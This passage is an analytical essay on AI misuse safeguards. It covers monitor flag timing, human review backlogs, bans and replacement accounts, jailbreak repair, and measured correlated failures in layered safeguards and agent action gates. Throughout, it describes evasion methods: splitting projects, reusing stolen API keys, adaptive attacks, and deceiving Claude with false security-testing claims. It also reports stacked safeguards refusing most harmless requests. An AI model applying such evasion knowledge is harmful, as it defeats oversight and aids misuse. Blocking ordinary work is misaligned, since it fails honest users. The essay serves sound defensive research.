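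The effect of an early flag depends on what the company does with it. An automatic block may stop harmless work. If the flag only starts an account review, catching a real misuser early leaves more time to respond, but a reviewer who finds nothing harmful in the conversation yet may dismiss the case. The benchmark scores only the first flag, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would have raised a second one at a better time.

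A flag inside the window may still come too late. Pramod and colleagues measure the window in messages, and an agent can get through ten messages in a few minutes. An automatic block could still work in that time, but human review probably couldn't.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged many refusals. With most of the models tested, they flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did no harm, which makes sense if a flag would stop the conversation. But a company that relies on friction wants a record of failed attempts, including refused requests for harmful help.

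The reported timing is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose each monitor's best threshold using the same transcripts they scored it on. Choosing it on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags on decomposition attacks by about 12 percentage points on average with Gemma. After the original prompts, one AI model wrote all the agent messages and simulated the tools. AI raters decided where the window opened for decomposition attacks, and in a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The main tests didn't include attackers who adapt to the monitor. A false-positive rate of 10% would mean a million false flags in the example of ten million users, so a large service would have to use a much stricter threshold and accept lower recall.

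### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers' documents from 2026 describe monitoring at several of these levels. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual "actors" and trust-based access. Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI's list of protections for the next model, which includes "account-level signals" alongside real-time checks. In September, OpenAI reported that it had made its safeguards for Astra better at using context from more than one conversation, and that it also looks for misuse outside the live exchange.

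OpenAI's statement on community safety says that people review flagged activity in context because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. This requires linking accounts, which is the hardest of the four kinds of monitoring.

Linking is harder still when people use the model through another company's app. OpenAI's guidance for developers describes a "safety identifier" that distinguishes an app's users, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking everyone. The guidance asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If a developer doesn't, the same person can return under a new identifier with no history. OpenAI has more control in its Daybreak programme, where verified members must also accept monitoring, according to The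 Next Web.

Some of the disclosed figures are hard to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the cyber safeguards for its Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The increase could come from higher recall, more false positives, or both. It would be easier to estimate q with recall and false-positive rates for whole accounts, and the typical time from a user's first harmful request to the first valid flag.

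Outsiders can test some of this. In *The Violation State* (2026), researchers repeatedly triggered copyright violations in more than 30 ChatGPT sessions. ChatGPT's safety behaviour was the same at the start of each new session, and the researchers received no account warnings and saw no sign of closer scrutiny. This is weak evidence about dangerous misuse, because OpenAI may track copyright violations less closely than requests about weapons. The researchers also note that account-level monitoring may work over longer periods than their test covered. To test that, researchers would need to use the same accounts for weeks and record when the first warning arrived.

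## Response: what happens after a flag, and how fast

A flag does not stop misuse until someone acts on it. The response, which the timing formula treated as a single delay, R, has several steps, and each can take longer than expected or fail. Response time runs from the first valid flag to the action that interrupts the misuse, including any wait for a reviewer.

### From flag to action

| Step | What sets its length | How it can fail |
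|---|---|---|
| Triage (ranking flags by urgency) | Number of flags, and how much of the ranking software can do | A serious case gets a low rank |
| Human review | Backlog, and how much account history the reviewer has to read | The reviewer sees only harmless-looking fragments and dismisses the case |
| Suspension or ban | How much evidence the company requires, and whether it looks for linked accounts first | The user returns under another identity |
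| Repair of the weakness | Time to notice the method, retrain and test | The repair stops one version of the method but not its variations |
| Report to authorities or victims | Time to gather evidence, and the speed of whoever receives the report | The user's identity is false, or the user is out of reach |
| Restriction of the service | Who has the authority to decide, and the cost to honest users | The company hesitates, or leaves an older model open |

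Even a slight shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose a team of ten reviewers can handle 480 flags a day and 500 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after 100 working days it contains 2,000 flags, and a new one waits about four days. With that wait alone, monitors would have to flag a five-day project within about a day of its start for a reviewer to see the flag before the project ends. Triage can move urgent cases to the front, but a user who splits a project into innocent-looking pieces may produce only flags that look minor.

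Deciding to close an account can take much longer than the seconds needed to close it. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a ban comes only after a suspension and a warning. Each stage requires further suspicious requests, so the user partly determines how long the process takes. The staged process protects honest people from losing their accounts over a few false flags, but it lets a misuser stop after the suspension and then resume more carefully.

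Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the company's response to the campaign mentioned earlier, in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers had deceived the model by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences.

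The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

The attackers worked much faster than the investigators, though ten days may be quick for an investigation of this size. In one example, the AI took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Extracting information from a database took another two to six hours. An attacker whose account stayed open until the end of the investigation would have had time for dozens of such tasks. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't say when the activity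 began.

### Bans and replacement accounts

A ban causes little delay if the user can open another account the same afternoon. Suppose a project needs 20 days of access and the company closes each account after five days. The user needs three replacements. The table shows how much time the user loses if the company bans faster, makes accounts harder to replace, or does both:

| Time to replace an account | Delay if each account lasts 5 days | Delay if each account lasts 2.5 days |
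|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 1.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 3 days | 9 days | 21 days |

The delay is the number of bans multiplied by the time lost to each one, which a second red team can measure. Faster bans add only two days of delay when accounts are easy to replace, but 12 days when the identity check is stricter.

Real misusers often come back after a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts that month. The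 operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

Large operations can prepare replacement accounts in advance. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training competing models. After Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably originated in Russia.

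Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This spares most honest users the check. But a banned user's new account may not be checked until it also looks suspicious, so these checks depend on monitoring.

An identity check on the account holder also doesn't help if the misuser uses somebody else's account, because the real owner can pass the check. Anthropic describes criminals who stole customers' API keys, the credentials that let software use an AI service, and used one of them for roughly three weeks. In another case, a French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing its traffic with the owners' own. To stop the misuse, somebody has to cancel the key, which may also interrupt the owner's legitimate work.

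Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, rather than banning them one at a time. This should make it harder for the organisation to return, but finding all the accounts takes time, and the first ones may stay open longer if investigators wait to find the rest.

Even a permanent ban covers only one company's service. The developer of the chikungunya platform added a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work. A company can share what it learns about a banned user, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case, but the other company then has to investigate and respond as well.

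### Repairing the weakness

A ban stops one user, but a repair can stop everyone who uses the same jailbreak. Even with the daily retraining in Clymer and colleagues' example, a repair can take longer than a day, because the developer first has to learn about the jailbreak. An output classifier might detect it, or somebody might post, report or sell it. If the discoverer keeps the jailbreak private and the classifiers miss it, the weakness could last for months.

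Some weaknesses also take longer to fix because they require new engineering. Anthropic reports that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, found a way around a control that hides Claude's full reasoning from users. Anthropic measured their campaigns between May and July 2026 and was still introducing new defences against the technique in September.

If red teams rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can test its repairs by giving testers variations of a jailbreak that worked, as Clymer and colleagues propose. This makes the result depend less on luck, and it can also show whether a repair stops the general method or only the version the developer has seen.

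Suppose 20 testers each receive a variation, and the next repair stops 16 of the 20 variations, or 80%. If every daily repair independently had that same 80% chance of stopping a given variation, the variation would last 1.25 days on average. At three answers a day, a misuser would get about four answers from it. If the chance were only 20%, the variation would last five days on average and give the misuser 15 answers.

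The repairs probably aren't independent, though. The four surviving variations may share a feature that the retraining doesn't address. If so, they could survive every later repair too. Testers would need to keep using them for several days to find out. This is a concern because the AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like those OpenAI had repaired in GPT-5.6.

The test can also make repairs look too fast. Testers submit successful answers for scoring, so the developer can easily learn which methods worked, whereas real misusers keep their successes to themselves. If the developer retrains on everything the testers submit, the test measures only the time needed to repair a weakness, not the time needed to notice it. In a fairer test, the developer would repair only the jailbreaks that the monitors had detected or that someone had made public. The test would also check that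 the model still answered harmless requests after each repair.

### Three policies and a one-month deadline

Bans and daily repairs may not be enough if the safeguards as a whole become weaker. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer three policies for responding to changes in estimated risk:

1. Before release, the developer tests the assistant's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
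2. After release, the red team keeps testing. Its members can spend months looking for weaknesses, and they can search social media and black markets for methods that other people have found.
3. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within one month. It improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant.

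The third policy depends on a forecast, because a developer that waited until risk crossed the threshold would act too late. The safety case therefore has to show that risk would stay below the threshold for at least another month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary. It stands in for a developer's own cautious estimate of the time it needs, and they expect developers to act sooner where they can. The safety case's evidence that the developer will meet the deadline is the policy itself. This is weak evidence because a company can sincerely promise to act within a month and then discover that retraining takes six weeks or that nobody has the authority to withdraw a profitable product. Records of earlier repairs would be more convincing, as would the response drills that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

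### When safeguards suddenly fail

To test whether one month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate many deployments in which novices begin harmful projects at random times. While the safeguards work, risk rises after release and then levels off. At a chosen date, somebody releases a universal jailbreak, and the safeguards stop having any effect. Risk rises again and eventually settles at a higher level.

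In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that corrects the problem within one month has two months to spare. The three months come from illustrative settings and aren't an estimate for any real AI system. The simulation also makes three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves exactly like one that never had any.
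- How quickly a person's chance of success grows depends only on their current chance of success and on the assistant they now have. Someone halfway through keeps the progress they have made and continues at the faster pace.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people start projects or when they start.

The last assumption seems the least likely to hold. A widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and many of them might start in the same week. The second assumption could also be too optimistic, since someone who has been stuck for weeks may have a long list of questions ready and get them all answered on the first day.

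After the jailbreak, the published pseudo-code seems to count a person's earlier progress twice. This appears to be a mistake, and if the simulation did the same, it would instead overestimate risk.

Other settings can give very different results. In the earlier worked example, safeguards lengthen the project from 20 working days to 30, and uplift is $88 million a year, below the promised limit of $100 million.

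If a jailbreak removes the ten days of evasion overnight, everyone already working on a project speeds up by half. Someone who was three days from finishing now needs two. People finish at a higher rate, so uplift jumps from $88 million to about $200 million a year on the first day. The company exceeds its limit before it has time to respond, because normal uplift was already close to the limit and some people were always near the end of their projects.

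Whether this breaks the company's promise depends on how the company measures uplift. If the limit applies to the total for a year, a brief increase may be acceptable. Suppose a year has 250 working days and the company fully restores the safeguards after four working weeks. The failure adds about $13 million of expected damage, which brings the year's uplift to about $101 million, just above the limit. If the company needs only one week, the total is about $91 million. A developer that adopts a one-month deadline should therefore say whether its threshold applies to the current rate of harm or to a yearly total, and run the simulation with its own estimates.

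### Misuse that finishes before the response

If misuse takes only hours, a response deadline of weeks is too long to stop it. Clymer and colleagues accept that one month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

Some cyberattacks already take only hours. Anthropic describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another group, after breaching a software provider, took about 34 hours to copy login tokens (which give access to accounts) for more than 40 organisations. An automatic block could interrupt such attacks, but a review that begins the next morning would be too late to stop the first one.

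A late response can still protect later victims. A Russian-speaking criminal described in the same Anthropic report attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. If the attacks came at a steady rate, interrupting the campaign after one day would have spared more than 20 of the companies. This works only when the harm is spread across many targets, and a late response doesn't help much if the first successful attack could cause a catastrophe.

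Some misuse is also hard to stop because it requires little use of the model. In another of Anthropic's cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the proposed work focused on weakening a virus, although similar knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous. The user had the finished document before a human reviewer was likely to see any of the conversation.

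For such uses, the company has to do more before it grants access. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, because classifiers can't reliably identify a person's intent. But restricting only the newest models leaves a gap. One researcher spent several weeks planning work on avian influenza with older Claude models, which had weaker safeguards, and moved to another weaker model when Anthropic retired the first. Anthropic believes the older models gave much less help than its best ones would have.

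A response can come after thousands of answers and still be early enough. Anthropic removed an account that had helped fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles. Most of the articles it identified had attracted little visible engagement. The operators needed readers as well as text, which gave Anthropic more time to act, although nobody knows whether the sites would have found an audience.

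A ban can also come after the user has gained something lasting. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group had already test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had returned to Claude within hours to find out why. It had also built simulation software that it could keep using after the ban, because the software works without Claude.

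### What published cases leave out

Companies' threat reports are the main public evidence of how quickly companies respond, but the reports rarely include all the dates needed to measure this. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT despite OpenAI's ban on access from there. The report includes what the accounts produced but not when OpenAI first flagged or banned them.

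| Case | First known activity | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Not given | Mid-September 2025 | Bans during the next ten days |
| Chikungunya research platform | Not given | May 2026 | Bans in May 2026; operator back within days |
| Software for an armed drone swarm, Russia | Mid-May 2026, with accounts opened from late 2025 | Not given | Bans, undated |
| Political hacking with stolen keys | Spring 2026 | Not given | Disrupted after about a month of activity, undated |
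| Two influence campaigns on US technology policy | Not given | Not given | Bans, by June 2026 |

None of these cases has a date for all three events. The chikungunya case comes closest to giving a response time. Detection and the bans both happened in May, so the response took less than a month. But the date of the first harmful request is missing, so outsiders can't tell how long the monitors took to notice it.

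The first warning sometimes comes from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp prompted the company to investigate a group in Cambodia. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The company may respond quickly to a tip, but a response time measured from the tip leaves out any earlier misuse that its own monitors missed.

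The reports also can't include misuse that nobody detected. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyse 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody knows how many such accounts there were in total, so we can't tell whether 832 is most of them or a small fraction. The cases that companies describe in detail aren't typical, either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones for its 2026 report.

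Published cases probably also overrepresent long projects. If monitors have a 10% chance each day of noticing a project, they notice 88% of projects that last 20 days but only 19% of those that last two. If both kinds were equally common, a company would find between four and five long projects for every short one. Its published cases would make misuse look slower than it is, and a response time of several days look more adequate than it is.

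## Whether stacked safeguards fail together

Companies put several safeguards around a model partly because of a simple calculation. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the second catches 90% of what gets past the first, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the calculation to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, which gives a one in ten billion chance that all ten fail together.

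Dung and Mai discuss ways to make AI systems themselves behave safely, not ways to prevent misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse safeguards and has the same problem. If all ten techniques fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of failure stays at 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

Most real combinations fall somewhere in between. The **joint miss rate** is the share of harmful cases that every layer misses. For two layers that judge the same requests and have miss rates p₁ and p₂, it is exactly:

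joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the **failure correlation**, the degree to which the two layers miss the same cases more often than chance would predict. If ρ is zero, only the multiplication remains. This table shows the result for two layers that each miss 10%:

| Failure correlation (ρ) | Joint miss rate | Of 100 requests that the first layer misses, the second catches |
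|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51 |
| 0.70 | 7.3% | 27 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.43, the second layer still halves the number of misses, so it may well be worth adding. But a company that assumed the layers fail independently would expect 1% of harmful requests to get through, when the true figure is almost 5%.

The correlation alone can be misleading if one layer is much better than the other. Suppose layer A misses 1% of harmful requests, and layer B misses 50%, including everything that A misses. B adds nothing to A, yet the correlation between them is only 0.10, because A catches most of the requests that B misses. It is safer to check the joint miss rate too. With three or more layers this is necessary, because the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the layers fail at once.

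### Why layers miss the same cases

When several failures have a single source, engineers call that source a common cause. For AI safeguards, the most likely common causes are requests that are hard for every layer, a model that several layers depend on, and a misuser who looks for weaknesses the layers share.

Two layers' misses can be correlated simply because some requests are hard for both, even if the layers have nothing else in common. Suppose that 80% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and each layer misses 2% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each layer misses 42%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. If the layers fail independently within each group, both miss 3.6% of all harmful requests, compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is about 0.28, and almost all of the requests that both miss are hard ones.

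Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams each write a version. The versions run side by side and vote on the answer. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

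Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random tests. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some tests eight programs failed at once, which would almost never happen if they failed independently. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, which suggests that people working separately still make mistakes in the same places.

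The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the conclusion that, for this particular problem, independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level." Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. The same limit applies to safeguards. By the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, a company would need about three million harmful test cases with no joint misses to show that its joint miss rate is below one in a million.

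Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this research to computer security. They call claims of independent failure "rarely (if ever) correct", but in experiments, systems with several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. The benefit depended on how much the failures overlapped.

The usual way to reduce the overlap is **design diversity**, which means deliberately building the layers differently. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several degrees of it. Separating the development teams stops them from copying one another's mistakes, but the layers receive the same inputs, and hard inputs still tend to defeat them together. Requiring the teams to use different methods can reduce the correlation further. If designers know where one layer is weak, they can also make the next layer especially strong there. Done well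 enough, this could in theory bring the correlation below zero, because each layer would succeed where the other failed.

If an AI company asks a second team to train another classifier on the same kind of data, the two classifiers differ mainly in who built them. A check on the account's history adds a different method. A monitor trained on jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals is tailored to the weaknesses of those refusals, at least for jailbreaks the company knows about.

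All of these estimates are less stable when misusers can experiment. If 1% of the wordings for a harmful request get past both classifiers, the joint miss rate is 1% when people choose wordings at random, but 100% once everyone copies one that works. Littlewood and Strigini similarly expect intrusions to follow a different pattern once attackers know about a vulnerability.

### Seven safeguards around one model

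Recommendations to stack safeguards on AI models usually assume that the safeguards make different mistakes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tried to measure whether this is true. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, openly available model with fairly weak built-in refusals, and later repeated the experiment with Llama 2, which refuses much more readily. Both models are old and far less capable than current ones.

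The safeguards were:

- a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable;
- a check for unusual patterns of characters and words;
- a guard model, which is a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers;
- two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at different depths;
- an instruction that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests;
- a method that sends the model several slightly altered copies of the request and follows the majority of its responses.

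An automated attack tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, three times for each safeguard. The attack was given the identity of the safeguard in place and adapted to it. Another AI model judged whether the answers were harmful, and a person checked a sample.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the question "do these safeguards fail together?" can mean three different things:

| Question | How to measure it |
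|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful answers past each safeguard? | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which requests succeed |
| Do two safeguards miss the same text? | Give both safeguards identical text |
| How often does the whole stack fail? | Attack the assembled stack |

The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to layers that check the same text. When an attacker adapts the wording of a request to each safeguard separately, one wording may get past the filter and another past the guard model. Both safeguards then count as having failed on that request, even though each might have caught the wording that got past the other.

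In the separate attacks on Vicuna, the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These figures alone don't show that the safeguards share serious weaknesses, because successes were similarly correlated when the model had no safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model three times, and the successes in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03, which is well within the measurement error.

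Much of the correlation came from the requests, because some harmful answers are easier to get from Vicuna than others, whichever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, 71% of the average correlation disappeared. On Llama 2 the same adjustment removed only 34%, but the attack succeeded so rarely that the baseline varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, too much for a useful comparison. The safeguards clearly don't fail independently, but the experiment can't show that any pair shares a weakness specific to that pair.

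The test with identical text produced an even more misleading number. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1, the worst possible value, because neither had blocked any of the 800 attack prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set four of the seven safeguards to block only about 1% of ordinary instructions, a common way to protect honest users. At that setting, these four passed on Vicuna's own answer to the attack prompts almost every time.

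A safeguard can block many prompts and still add little protection. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the results were nearly the same as with no safeguard, because Llama 2 would have refused most of those prompts anyway. An evaluator who credited the probe with stopping 64% of attacks would overstate its effect.

The guard model was so much stronger against the first attack that it hid the contribution of the others. It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, and adding the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the six without it:

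| Version of the system | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Strongest of the six safeguards alone | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate attacks | 47% |
| All six, attacked as one system | 57% |

The 47% is the share of requests on which the separate attacks beat every safeguard. Multiplying the six success rates would give about 14%, a much worse prediction. Each rate already includes the requests that Vicuna refuses by itself, so multiplying counts those refusals six times.

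Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions among the safeguards, since some of them change the text that later ones see. But chance may explain much of the gap, because the attack doesn't succeed on the same requests every time. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs against the undefended model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The prediction treats a request as protected if any one of the separate attacks failed, so it counts some chance failures as protection.

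One of the pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested supports this explanation. The improbable-text filter and the unusual-pattern check don't alter the text, so they have little chance to interact. The prediction for the pair was still too low, at 65% against a measured 72%. Whatever the cause, testing the safeguards separately made the stack look stronger than it was. None of their four pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

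The results for harmless requests, which involved no attack and came out the same in all three runs, are better evidence of interaction. Vicuna alone refused 8% of these requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60% of the requests, but the assembled stack refused 83%. For 23 of the 100 requests, the stack refused even though no single safeguard had led to a refusal. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack answered only two. Honest users would therefore have faced refusals caused by all seven safeguards, although almost all of the protection came from one.

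The guard model, which had seemed almost sufficient against the first attack, made little difference against a second automated attack that worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. The second attack succeeded on 19% of requests with the guard model in place and on 22% without any safeguards. A company that had chosen its layers using only the first attack would have relied mainly on the layer whose results changed most between the two attacks.

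Larger commercial models and their safeguards may give different results. Failure correlation will also be harder to measure on them, since a safeguard has to fail fairly often before anyone can see which failures it shares with the others. The full stack around Llama 2 stopped all 300 attacks, so there were no joint failures to study.

### A rule layer and four model judges

The attack on Vicuna's safeguards adapted to them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) examines how layers of safeguards overlap when nobody is adapting to them. It studies gates for AI agents, which check each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out.

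Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough that a gate should block them. One gate was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns. The other four were AI models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both it and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

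Yang expresses such results as a number of **multiplication-equivalent layers**, the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, then:

n = ln P / ln g

For the two judges, P is 0.052 and g is 0.105, so n is about 1.3. Together they gave as much protection as 1.3 independent judges. For the rule layer and the judge, n is about 2.1. Because this is above 2, they missed slightly fewer actions together than they would have if their misses were independent, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

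The measure n is lowest when the weaker layer misses everything the better layer misses. This floor is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates, and it rises as the rates move apart. In the earlier example, one layer misses 1% and the other misses 50%, including everything the first misses, so n is at its floor of 1.74. An evaluator who didn't know the floor might think that the second layer was adding most of an independent layer's protection when it was adding nothing.

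In the next table, an action that a layer sends to a human reviewer counts as missed, so the figures differ slightly from those above:

| Gates | Dangerous actions that all of them missed (of 560) | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic judges (Haiku and Opus) | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| All three Anthropic judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
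| Rules and one judge (Opus) | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The rules combined with any one judge missed between 7 and 14 actions, fewer than the 19 that all four judges missed together. Choosing judges from different companies helped much less. Yang later tested a DeepSeek judge on most of the actions, and the pair it formed with the OpenAI judge was worth only 1.26 layers.

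Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's misses by 20%. But the new rules caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges. A company that evaluated only its rule layer would have reported clear progress, although the stack was no safer.

The result for rules and judges has several weaknesses. Yang's project produced the rules and all three sets of actions, and tuned or patched the rules on two of those sets. On the third, which covers cloud systems and similar topics, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions, so even if their misses were fully independent of a judge's, they would let through about half of what the judge missed. Yang also tried the gates on 558 risky commands that another team had collected. Every gate missed most of them, and the overlap in misses between rules and judges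 was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges in the main data, but the tests weren't precise enough to establish independence. The difficulty of the actions explained between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses by pairs of judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. The rest could come from similar training, from difficulty that the measure didn't capture, or from something else.

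Yang notes that the judges' correlations resemble those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. This resemblance is weak support, because the current version finds correlations just as high when the model has no safeguards. The two studies also tested very different threats. On Vicuna, the simple text filters did almost nothing because the attack adapted to them. Yang acknowledges that someone who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Rules may therefore complement model judges well against careless or unsophisticated misuse, but a company shouldn't rely on the 1.3% figure against someone studying its defences.

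A company may not know which layers it has measured. Yang asked for the newest version of one Anthropic judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In most of those batches, only the model name recorded with each response showed the substitution. It affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud set and 32% of those in another set. If a company's monitors change in this way, two layers that it chose for their differences could end up running on the same model.

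### Actions that a gate sends to a reviewer

Yang's gates could allow an action, stop it, or refer it to a human reviewer. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while each of the other gates referred between 2 and 17. The study had no reviewers, so Yang calculated every result twice, once counting referrals as catches and once as misses.

The choice greatly affected how good the OpenAI judge appeared to be:

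| Result for the OpenAI judge | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Actions it catches that the other three judges miss | 21 | 13 |

This judge is by far the most accurate of the four and overlaps least with the others if referrals count as catches, but it is about average if they count as misses. The choice of how to count referrals reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred more actions.

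Counting a referral as a catch makes sense if the action waits until a competent reviewer decides. If the action goes ahead in the meantime and nobody reads the queue, the referral stops nothing. If every referral counts as a catch, a gate could get a perfect score by referring everything, but the company would gain no protection unless it hired enough people to review it all.

Real services will often be in between, because reviewers make mistakes and fall behind. If reviewers stopped half of the OpenAI judge's referrals in time, its effective miss rate would be about 5.6%. To calculate the miss rate of a monitor that refers cases to people, a company therefore also needs to know how its response time compares with the time the misuse takes.

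### Identity checks, bans and human response

Neither study tested identity checks, account bans or human reviewers, so we can infer little from the studies' correlations about how these layers fail. Every safeguard Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, and every one of Yang's gates, examined text or a model's response to it. An identity check uses different information, so we can hope that it will fail in different cases.

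These layers can still fail together, even if they look unrelated on a list of safeguards. For example, a misuser who steals a vetted researcher's account can weaken four of them. The identity check has already approved the owner, and the service refuses fewer requests from trusted accounts. A reviewer who sees a flag may dismiss it because the account belongs to a real laboratory. If the company bans the account, the researcher loses access, while the misuser moves on to another stolen account.

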